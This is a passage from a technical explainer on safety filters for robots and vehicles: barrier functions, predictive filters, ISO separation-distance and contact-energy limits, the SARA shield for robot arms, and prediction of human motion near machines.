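| 1 m | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

At 3 m and closer, the barrier condition prevents the cart from speeding up. If the cart is still going at 2 m/s at 1.3 m, it has to brake at 1.7 m/s² or more, although the switching rule would still let it accelerate. This only happens when something unexpected occurs, such as a person stepping into the cart's path. A cart approaching from farther away begins to brake gently at 3 m and has slowed to about 1.4 m/s by 1.3 m. It never brakes harder than about 1 m/s², half of what the brakes can do. However, the approach takes longer. The cart covers the last 3 m in two seconds under the switching rule, but under the barrier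 condition it is still 0.3 m short after that time and moving slowly forward.

A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 10/s, the monitor starts to forbid speeding up at 1.2 m, the same distance as under the switching rule with a cycle of 0.1 s. In both cases the cart may use up its entire margin in one cycle. Hsu and colleagues require α to be smaller than one divided by the cycle length, since otherwise the margin could become negative before the monitor acts again.

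Many actions may satisfy the condition, so the monitor chooses the one closest to the task controller's proposal:

minimise (u − u_task)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors and brakes.

For the cart, the answer is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and b(αh/v − 1). A robot arm has several motors, so u is a list of numbers. In most machines dh/dt depends linearly on these numbers, which makes finding the answer a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Wabersich and colleagues describe a robot arm that shares its workspace with staff in an industrial kitchen. Recalculating the arm's whole trajectory whenever something moved was too slow, but a barrier filter could adjust the trajectory as the arm worked. Another filter of this family kept a racing drone inside its permitted area at 100 km/h, using only the drone's onboard computer.

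Finding h is difficult. If V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, but the designer must still compute it. There is no general method for finding h for complicated machines, so designers often construct it by hand for a smaller envelope.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs neither V nor h. In every cycle it searches for a plan of N actions:

minimise (u₀ − u_task)² over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

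subject to

- the plan starts in the present state and follows the model of the machine
- every action is within the limits of the motors and brakes
- no state in the plan is in the failure set
- the last state is in a terminal safe set.

The terminal safe set is a small safety envelope that the designer already knows. For the cart, it consists of the states where the cart stands still without touching the person. The filter executes only the first action of its plan and then searches again from the new state. The rest of the plan is needed only as proof that a safe continuation exists, which is enough by the induction argument in the previous section.

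The predictive shield worked similarly but tested only one fallback, while the filter can choose any plan the machine can follow. With a long enough horizon, it could let the cart on the walkway in the previous section get clear of the approaching cyclist before braking. It can also make smaller corrections than the switching rule. At 1.1 m and 2 m/s, it brakes at about 1 m/s² for the next cycle, because full braking from then on will still be enough.

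A plan with N steps that ends at rest can start from a speed of at most N × b × 0.1 s. With 5 steps, the cart has no valid plan above 1 m/s, even in an empty hall. With 10 steps, it has a plan at 2 m/s but must brake fully at once. With 15 steps, it can drive at 2 m/s and brake only when someone is near. As N grows, the set of states with a valid plan approaches the largest possible envelope, but each search takes longer. Hess and colleagues point out that the worst-case computing time and the reliability of the solver become problems for machines with nonlinear motion.

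The plan's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the model. Tube model predictive control allows for disturbances by planning for an ideal machine and surrounding the plan with a "tube" that contains every path the real machine could take. A second controller keeps the tube narrow by steering the real machine back towards the plan. The filter then tightens the constraints on the plan. It enlarges the failure set by the width of the tube, shrinks the terminal safe set, and reserves some motor or braking power for the second controller's corrections.

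Suppose the second controller can keep the cart within 5 cm of its planned position if it has 0.4 m/s² of braking in reserve. The plan can then use only 1.6 m/s² of braking, and its stopping point must be at least 5 cm from the person. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1.25 m to stop under the plan, so it has to start braking 1.3 m from the person. Without the tube, it could wait until it was 1 m away.

Hsu and colleagues describe a method called FaSTrack that computes the width of the tube in advance by solving a pursuit game, in which a detailed model of the machine chases the simple model used for planning. The width is the largest gap that can open between the two models. The game can be solved on a grid only if the detailed model doesn't have too many variables. Because the game doesn't include obstacles, the result remains valid when the machine moves to a new building.

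### When the program has no solution

Barrier filters and predictive filters both solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Sometimes the problem is infeasible, meaning that no action satisfies all the constraints. For example, if the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.9 m from a person, no plan can stop it in time. This could happen because someone stepped out from behind a shelf or because a disturbance was larger than the design assumed. Even when a solution exists, the computer may not find it before the cycle ends.

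A barrier filter can bring about such a state by itself, because it looks only at the present moment. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, call the resulting actions "myopic", and name the limits of motors and brakes as one of the main difficulties in finding a valid barrier function. Suppose a designer uses the plain distance d as the margin instead of d − v²/(2b). Acceleration doesn't appear in the rate of change of d, which is just −v, so the designer applies the barrier condition twice, first to d and then to the quantity αd − v. This is a standard technique, and gives the limit

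u ≤ α²d − 2αv.

With α = 5/s and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter does not slow the cart until it is 0.8 m from the person, but the cart needs 1 m to stop. At 0.7 m the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so the problem becomes infeasible. The filter finds a solution in every cycle before that. The formula doesn't contain b, so it doesn't account for the strength of the brakes.

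Disturbances can cause the same problem even with a good barrier function. If the person might walk towards the cart at 0.2 m/s, the margin can shrink 0.2 m/s faster. At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, with h = 0.15 m and α = 1/s, the cart would have to brake at 2.05 m/s². The designer should have subtracted the distance the person can walk while the cart brakes, so that the intervention started earlier. Garg and colleagues describe robust barrier functions that account for this worst case.

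If a predictive filter can't find a new plan, it can keep following the last one it found, as the predictive shield does. This works as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds and no new obstacle has appeared. A barrier filter doesn't store a plan, so its designer must provide a separate fallback.

Another common remedy is to soften the constraints. The designer adds slack variables, which measure how far a plan breaks each constraint, and penalises them. The optimisation problem then always has a solution, so the filter always has an action to execute, but the plans it accepts are no longer guaranteed to be safe.

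How much harm comes from allowing overrun depends on the penalty for it. Suppose the cart is at 1.1 m and 2 m/s, and the task controller wants to hold that speed. Braking at 1 m/s² keeps the cart safe, while holding speed makes even the best plan overrun by 0.1 m. If the filter adds one point for each m/s² of correction and five points for each metre of overrun, braking adds 1 point and holding speed adds 0.5. The filter picks the lower total, so it lets the cart drive on even though a safe action is available. If the penalty is more than ten points per metre, the filter brakes. Designers therefore try to make the penalty large enough that the filter uses slack only when no safe action is available. Even then, Wabersich and colleagues warn, there is no guarantee that the slack will later return to zero and the machine will return to its envelope.

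Softening the task constraints is safer. In one program that Garg and colleagues describe, a slack variable lets the machine reach its goal late. A second variable lets the program adjust α, with a penalty, so that the margin may shrink faster than planned. Neither variable lets the machine cross the edge of the envelope, because the barrier condition at h = 0 is the same for every α.

### How the methods compare in tests

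Hess and colleagues compared the three kinds of filter in the simulation described in the first section, in which a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. All three filters stopped the vehicle in time.

| Filter | Settings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rule | Largest possible envelope | Brakes fully from 3.6 m |
| Barrier function | Same envelope, α = 2/s | Brakes gently from 6.6 m, later at up to about 4 m/s² |
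| Predictive filter | 30 steps of 0.05 s, ending at rest | Brakes late and hard, much like the switching rule |

The formulas in the paper give the distances for the first two filters and the peak of about 4 m/s². The barrier filter gave the smoothest ride. The predictive filter came close to the switching rule, although it was not given the largest envelope. With 30 steps, it could plan a stop from up to 7.5 m/s, which is above the vehicle's 6 m/s. With 15 steps, the limit would have been 3.75 m/s, so the problem would have been infeasible from the start.

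The simulation had one stationary obstacle, an exact model and perfect sensors, so it shows how the filters brake but not how they handle errors. It also makes the barrier filter look better than it would in practice, because designers rarely know the largest envelope for a real machine.

The pendulum test by Wabersich and colleagues is closer to practice in that respect, because each filter used the envelope its own method produced. The pendulum had to stay within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright while the task controller pushed it at full power for six seconds, first one way and then the other. All the filters kept it within bounds. A simple switching filter with a hand-made envelope switched rapidly back and forth, and the Hamilton-Jacobi filter switched much less because its envelope was larger. The barrier filter eliminated the rapid switching but had a noticeably smaller envelope.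 Of all the filters, the predictive filter changed the commands least with 20 steps and most with only two, but the 20-step version needed several orders of magnitude more computing while the pendulum was running.

Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would have done if it had known all the task controller's commands in advance. It would have intervened only in the first two seconds. The real filters differed far less from one another than from this ideal, so a designer probably loses little by choosing the method that suits the machine's size and computer, provided that the method's assumptions hold.

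| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | A model with up to about six variables, and bounds on disturbances | The largest possible envelope, apart from numerical error | Long computation in advance, repeated when obstacles change; abrupt interventions with the switching rule |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a neural network | A model or simulator, and training | Nothing by itself; at best a statistical or formal bound from a separate check | Some unsafe states may count as safe |
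| Control barrier function | A valid h that respects the limits of motors and brakes | The machine stays where h ≥ 0, if the model is right and the cycles are short enough | Early intervention, and often a small envelope; very little computing in operation |
| Predictive safety filter | An accurate model, a terminal safe set and a fast solver | Safety from any state with a valid plan, if the model is exact | Heavy computing in every cycle |
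| Tube model predictive control | The same, plus bounds on disturbances and a controller that follows the plan | The same, for every disturbance within the bounds | Wider margins and a more complicated design |

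## How close to a person may a robot arm work, and when may it touch one?

Factories use two rules for robot arms that work near people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops early enough to be still before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person only if the contact is too weak to cause pain or injury. Both rules set an action boundary because they limit how fast the arm may move at a given moment.

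The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for building robots into workplaces, listed both methods without explaining how to apply them. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added formulas and contact limits in 2016, as described in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). It remained a recommendation until ISO (2025) moved most of its requirements into the second edition of the standard. ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so engineers can only verify a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program.

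### The protective separation distance

Suppose a person walks towards an arm while the arm moves towards them, and the monitor orders a stop. The gap between them at that moment has to cover everything that happens until the arm is still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of this protective separation distance:

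S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) is the person's approach. They walk at speed v_h during the system's reaction time T_r and the braking time T_s.
- S_r = v_r T_r is the arm's travel at its full speed v_r before the brakes take hold.
- S_s is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor notices it.
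- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, and an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes to a stop in 0.3 s.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
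| Intrusion and position errors | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. Better brakes therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. If the arm could stop in 0.15 s, the distance would shrink by about 0.32 m, with 0.24 m of that because the person would not walk as far.

Engineers take the person's speed from another standard, ISO 13855, which covers where to place light curtains and other safeguards. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard sets 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2 m/s, the first term grows to 0.80 m and the total to 1.25 m. A running person can exceed both speeds, and the distance may then be too short.

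The intrusion distance depends on the sensor. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. Its intrusion distance is 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the diameter in millimetres of the smallest object it reliably detects. The distance is zero for a curtain that detects a 14 mm finger and 128 mm for one that detects only objects of 30 mm or more.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 keeps this pattern. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as approach speed times stopping time, plus a reaching distance and a supplement, with a minimum of 100 mm. The formula has no separate term for the machine's own travel, which is reasonable for a machine that stays behind its light curtain. A humanoid robot might walk towards the curtain, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* counts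 the robot's approach as well as the person's. Because the robot's stopping time also depends on its balance and its point in the stride, the paper uses the longest stopping time measured. It doesn't present the resulting distance as certified. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855* (2024) lists among the changes a new calculation of a dynamic separation distance for mobile machines in general.

Annex L of ISO's 2025 standard covers the separation distance for robot arms and is normative, meaning binding. Hartmann and colleagues compared the old and new texts and report that Annex L keeps the original formulas from ISO/TS 15066. The instruction handbook for each installation must now also state the stopping distances and the number of people the calculation allows for.

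The separation distance still depends heavily on the values an engineer chooses. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a human speed of only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, the separation distance is about 0.35 m, but it would be 0.53 m at a human speed of 1.6 m/s. The paper uses the distance only for evaluation, reporting how long the arm was closer than that to participants who kept reaching into its workspace.

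### From fixed zones to distances recomputed in each cycle

Many installations use a laser scanner to monitor two fixed fields on the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the arm runs at normal speed while the outer warning field is empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed that field, and stops when they enter the inner protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.09 m and the warning field at 2.09 m, the arm runs at half speed when a person is at 1.59 m.

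An engineer sets these boundaries in advance, so they must allow for the arm's most dangerous movement. As a result, the arm stops for someone 1 m away even when it is barely moving. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* keeps the boundaries fixed but fits them better to the workplace. Its system tracks where people stand, builds a heat map, and proposes new boundaries, which it compares with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space.

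A monitor that measures the arm's speed can continually recompute the distance the arm must keep from a person. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the stop zone is a set of spheres around the arm's links, the rigid segments between its joints. Every 0.1 s the monitor recalculates the spheres' radii, which increase with the arm's speed. This monitoring lengthened production time by 11% compared with a run without interventions, a smaller increase than under a conventional method that slows the arm according to distance.

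The formula also works in reverse. Given the present distance d, it yields the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this limit in a form equivalent to

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

where a is the arm's deceleration and C now contains all the allowances. The arm in the worked case decelerates at 3.3 m/s², which gives the following limits for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

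| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.58 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 1.43 m/s |

This rule can still slow the work severely. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of an arm picking up and putting down objects near a person, whose movements came from a recording. They assumed slower reactions and weaker brakes, so the arm had to stop whenever the person was within 0.49 m. It averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. A controller with a control barrier function, the gradual kind of limit from the previous section, completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path. A second version also slowed the arm and kept it near the path, reducing the average deviation by 63%.

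The improvement came partly from letting the arm dodge the person and partly from a less cautious assumption about how the person moves. The barrier function uses their measured speed and acceleration instead of a constant 1.6 m/s. With the settings Parma and colleagues used, an arm moving at 1 m/s towards someone standing still needs 1.48 m of separation under the classical formula, while the edge of the predicted envelope lies at 0.60 m.

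The 0.25 m allowance can be too small when a person speeds up. The arm needs 0.55 s to react and stop, and in that time a person who starts from rest and accelerates steadily at more than about 1.7 m/s² moves more than 0.25 m. A reaching hand can easily do this. Parma and colleagues argue that the allowance absorbs changes in the person's acceleration and that the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but these updates don't shorten the time the arm needs to react and stop. Learned forecasts of human movement, covered in the next section, raise the same problem.

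### How hard may the arm touch a person?

Keeping the arm away from people rules out some useful work, such as handing someone a tool. Power and force limiting allows such contact, and it too amounts to a limit on speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) sets out. The calculation treats a body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F²/(2k), so a force limit for a body part can also serve as an energy limit E. A mass m at speed v carries an energy of ½mv², and the speed limit is therefore

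v ≤ √(2E/m).

The mass in this formula is the effective mass, or how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. It depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the push, much as a door feels heavier when someone pushes it near the hinge. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg can move at about 0.5 m/s under a limit of 0.49 J, but only 0.1 m/s under a limit of 0.02 J.

The energy that goes into squeezing a body part depends greatly on whether the part can move away. The machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions distinguishes a clamped hand from an upper arm that the robot merely pushes aside. A clamped hand absorbs all the energy of the moving mass. A free hand starts moving with the robot, so less energy goes into squeezing it. For a free body part, the energy available for squeezing is ½μv², where μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h) combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part.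 For a 4 kg robot and a 0.6 kg hand, μ is 0.52 kg. At 0.5 m/s, only about 0.06 J of the robot's 0.49 J can go into deforming the free hand.

A contact also has a brief phase and a lasting one. The first half second contains the impact, with its high peak force. If the person is clamped, a steady squeeze follows. (The standard's terms are "transient" and "quasi-static", which some authors use for the two phases and others for free and clamped contact.)

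If the 4 kg mass moves at 0.5 m/s into a clamped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force peaks at about 270 N after 11 milliseconds, when the hand has compressed by less than 4 mm. A robot that stops when it detects contact may take 100 milliseconds to react, so it can relieve the squeeze that follows but can't reduce the peak. The monitor can limit the peak only by slowing the arm before it touches anyone.

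Sharp shapes concentrate the energy of an impact on a smaller area and can cut the skin. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) collected energy limits for different tool shapes and body parts in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. The speeds below follow from their limits for the hand, assuming an effective mass of 4 kg.

| Shape that hits the hand | Limit if clamped | Speed if clamped | Limit if free | Speed if free |
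|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.67 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.16 m/s | 2.0 J | 1.00 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.43 m/s |

A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt object because the limits are based on different kinds of harm. The blunt limits come from the standard's final draft and correspond to studies of when people begin to feel pain. The limits for sharp shapes come from laboratory studies of skin damage, which used substitutes for human tissue. For free contact, Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the dew claws used in those tests. A wedge that stays within its limit may therefore still hurt, even if it doesn't break the skin.

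Annex M of the 2025 standard lists contact limits for 29 body regions, with the same values as in 2016. Unlike the separation formula, the annex is informative, not binding. Hartmann and colleagues still consider it essential because the binding text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. They expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many high-speed tasks.

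### One control cycle of SARA shield

SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich, combines the two rules. It lets an arm move fast while no contact is possible, and limits its energy when contact is possible. It grew out of the shield by Thumm and Althoff that an earlier section mentioned, which brought the arm to a full stop before anyone could touch it. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, added a mode for handing over objects that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. SARA shield replaces this crawl with an energy limit for each kind of contact. On the physical robot it ran 166.7 times a second, so one control cycle lasted 6 milliseconds:

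1. The shield turns the task controller's proposal into an intended trajectory. As in model predictive shielding, it checks one cycle of this trajectory followed by the fallback, here a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a stop along the same path.
2. It computes the reachable set of the person and of the arm for each short interval until the stop. It encloses each body part and each link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. The person's capsules grow at 1.6 m/s, with additions for measurement errors and delays.
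3. If no capsule of the person overlaps a capsule of the arm in the same interval, no contact is possible and the movement passes.
4. If two capsules do overlap, the shield checks whether the body part could become clamped, either against a fixed object such as a table or between two links of the arm.
5. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
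6. If every interval passes, the shield accepts the movement. Otherwise the arm follows the last verified failsafe trajectory.

The guarantee relies on the induction argument from the second section, with a stopped arm as the safe resting state. The failsafe trajectory may now include contact with a person if the contact is weak enough.

Suppose the arm from the worked case moves at 1 m/s towards a hand 0.5 m away. Leaving aside measurement errors and the single cycle before braking, the arm and hand could meet after 0.22 s at the earliest. By then the arm would have slowed to 0.25 m/s, and with an effective mass of 4 kg it would have 0.13 J of kinetic energy. Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield would block the movement, because the arm would need a starting distance of 0.63 m to stop before contact. SARA shield allows it with a blunt gripper, for which the limit is 0.49 J. With an edged tool,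 the limit is 0.375 J if the hand is free, so SARA shield still allows the movement. If the tool could pin the hand to a table, the limit is 0.02 J and SARA shield blocks the movement.

The shield therefore has to detect possible clamping without raising too many false alarms. At a workbench, a person's hand can nearly always reach the table, so a simple overlap test would treat most contacts as clamping. The shield rules out clamping if the gap between link and table stays wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the relevant surfaces. It has to check every point because the far end of a turning link can swing towards the table while the nearest point moves away.

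Two stacked hands can fill a gap that is too wide for one. The shield therefore treats body parts that could touch each other as one larger part, with their combined thickness and the lowest of their clamping limits. It does the same when the hands belong to different people.

For its energy check, SARA shield calculates the kinetic energy from the motion of all joints up to the link concerned. This calculation doesn't require the direction of contact, unlike a 2012 method by Haddadin and colleagues, which also assumed that the person stands still. The energy check compares the energy only at the start and end of each interval, whereas the clamping check includes a margin for what the arm does in between. This omission matters little when intervals last a few milliseconds, but a strict proof would have to account for it.

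### Efficiency and contact tests

Thumm and colleagues first tested how much work an arm gets done under different rules. Six participants each performed five tasks at a table, such as building a block tower, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. A motion-tracking system recorded each of the 30 trials for three minutes while the real arm stood still. The researchers then simulated an arm moving between two points on the same table, and calculated how much of its path it completed compared with an arm that had no monitor.

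| Rule | Share of the path completed, blunt tool | Proof under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% | No |
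| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Distinguishing free contact from clamping raised the share from 82.3% to 92.6%. With sharp tools, the full shield still reached 92.5%, because most possible contacts were free ones. Its check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, a small part of a cycle.

The fixed zone did badly largely because the tasks kept people inside it almost all the time. In a factory where workers only occasionally approach the arm, a fixed zone would do much better. The recorded people also had no moving robot to react to. They might have kept their distance from a real one, or deliberately blocked its way.

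A test on a physical arm with an edged tool partly answered this. With a person working beside it, the arm completed 93.7% of the unshielded path under SARA shield and 55.9% under the rule that stops at the last moment. Both figures are close to the simulated ones. Under SARA shield, the arm slowed only slightly when free contact was possible and kept moving slowly when clamping was possible. Under the stopping rule, it had to wait for the person to clear the area.

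The researchers then checked whether contacts stayed within the limits. For clamping, the arm pressed against a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. They had entered the body part's position by hand, so the test covered energy control but not the detection of people. A separate force sensor limited the sustained clamping force, which SARA shield doesn't handle itself.

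To test free contact, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and calculated the energy from the height of its swing. Every result was below the limit, but this is weaker evidence than the force measurements because the swing height reflects only the energy the pendulum carried away. At higher speeds the results were far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the collision was less elastic than they had assumed, in which case some energy was lost in the contact itself. If the arm hit a person, part of that energy would deform tissue, which causes the injury.

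### The dispute over 0.25 m/s

Two of the rules in the comparison use a speed of 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues took it from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, which they read as treating any contact below that speed as safe if the robot's surfaces are blunt. They object that a speed limit alone ignores mass. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4 kg has an energy of 0.125 J, which is well below the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact with the hand but above the 0.11 J limit for the face. An effective mass above about 16 kg would exceed the hand limit too. The reduced-speed mode excludes sharp tools, for which the energy would be six times the limit for an edge against a clamped hand.

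They also criticise the draft for estimating the mass as half of the robot's total mass, whatever its posture. They cite Kirschner and colleagues, who found this estimate incorrect and recommended using the effective mass at the point of contact instead.

The objection to a universal safe speed is sound, but it is less clear how far it applies to the published standard. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 text sets 250 mm/s as the maximum for a safety function called reduced speed, and that it also requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. An integrator who measures these properly should find that a heavy arm pushes too hard at that speed. The limit would be dangerous mainly if an integrator relied on it instead of measuring.

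### What SARA shield assumes about people

SARA shield's guarantee has conditions too. The shield must receive the position of every body part, within a fixed error and delay. The experiments used a laboratory motion-tracking system, and a factory would have to meet the same limits with laser scanners or depth cameras. The shield also needs a map of everything that could trap someone. It assumes body sizes at the 95th percentile of the population, so someone has to notify the system when an unusually large person works beside the arm.

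The energy check leaves out the person's own speed, on the assumption that people won't move into harmful contact themselves. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because a 0.6 kg hand swinging at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 J, which is over the limit for blunt contact even if the arm it hits is parked. But people also bump into things by accident, and the guarantee doesn't cover the energy they add.

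The assumed top speed of 1.6 m/s is easier to dispute. SARA shield applies it to every body part, including hands, and cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. Thumm and Althoff cited the same edition for a speed of 2 m/s, and Pilz gives 2 m/s for the upper limbs under the 2024 edition. In the example with the hand 0.5 m away, a reach at 2 m/s could lead to contact sooner, at 0.19 s, when the arm would still be moving at 0.38 m/s and would carry 0.29 J instead of 0.13 J. That is still within the limit for a blunt contact with the hand, but the limit for an edge striking a free upper arm is 0.2 J. In that case, the shield would allow the movement at an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s and refuse it at 2 m/s.

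## How does a monitor predict what people will do?

The most cautious prediction is that a person may move at top speed in any direction at any moment. SARA shield, the robot-arm monitor from the previous section, predicts human motion this way. A hand that can move at up to 2 m/s may be anywhere within 0.4 m of its present position after 0.2 s, and within 0.8 m after 0.4 s. Doubling the time increases the region's volume eightfold, from 0.27 m³ to 2.1 m³.

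The monitor only has to predict as far ahead as the machine needs to stop, so this method suits an arm that stops within a few tenths of a second. The cart from earlier sections needs a second to stop from 2 m/s. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can reach any point in a circle of 8 m². If there is one person for every two square metres of floor, an average of four people can reach any given spot, so the monitor will rarely let the cart drive at 2 m/s.

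### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a robot's planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe once its surroundings in a dense crowd become complicated enough. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists. *Frozone* (2020) describes the same problem, in which the robot halts or oscillates because its program calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. The evasive manoeuvres can also be dangerous. In a cafeteria run reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

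Trautman argues that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their forecast paths leave no gap. People would often move apart to let the robot through, but a program that forecasts each person separately does not account for this. Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts how people and the robot will make room for each other.

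A study with 488 runs tested a cooperative robot planner in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

A safety monitor cannot easily rely on people to cooperate, because someone looking at a phone may not step aside. A designer can build the assumption of cooperation into the task controller but leave it out of the monitor. The robot then approaches a closed group slowly enough to stop if nobody moves. Monitors for automated cars do rely on assumptions about other drivers, which the next section covers.

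### Narrowing the prediction

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) proposes a compromise between the worst case and a purely probabilistic forecast. It computes a reachable set for the person, but uses a model of their behaviour to shrink it. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022), for example, includes only the range of actions that covers 95% of the predicted probability. If a worker walks at 1.5 m/s, the region they could reach in one second is 3 m across in the worst case. If the model predicts that they will stay within 20° of the line to their workbench, the region is only about 1 m wide.

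The worker might be going somewhere else, so the monitor needs a way to detect that the model is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep a running measure of confidence in the model. The model gives each action u a probability

P(u) ∝ e^(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) is higher the more directly the action leads to the person's presumed goal. If β is large, the person almost always takes the direct way. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. Other researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model explains this person at the moment, and update it after every observation.

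Suppose a person with a distant goal can take a 1 m step in any of four directions, and the program starts by giving β = 0 and β = 3 equal probability. With β = 0, a step to the left has a probability of 25%. With β = 3, it has a probability of about 4.5%, and a step straight towards the goal has a probability of 91%. If the person steps left, the probability of β = 3 falls from 50% to 4.5/(4.5 + 25), or 15%, by Bayes' rule. After a second step to the left, it falls to 3%, and the program predicts that the person is about equally likely to move in any direction.

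Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. In one set-up, the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the program did not know about. The drone almost always kept a safe distance when the program kept a running measure of its confidence. When the confidence was fixed, whether high or low, the drone came closer to people and took longer to reach its goal. In another set-up, where people walked to a destination missing from the model, the distances were similar for all versions, but the drone with the running measure reached its goal several seconds sooner.

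The drone planner from Fisac and colleagues rejects a path if the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any single moment. It treats the highest of these chances as the risk of the whole path, so a path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, but argue that the drone replans constantly and can leave a path once the predicted risk rises.

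A monitor can also use the confidence measure with reachable sets. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* computes the person's reachable set in advance for every level of confidence, so the monitor can switch to a larger set as soon as the person leaves the expected path. The computation has five variables, which is still few enough to solve on a grid. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also adjusts the bounds on a person's actions as confidence changes.

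### Guessing what kind of person it is

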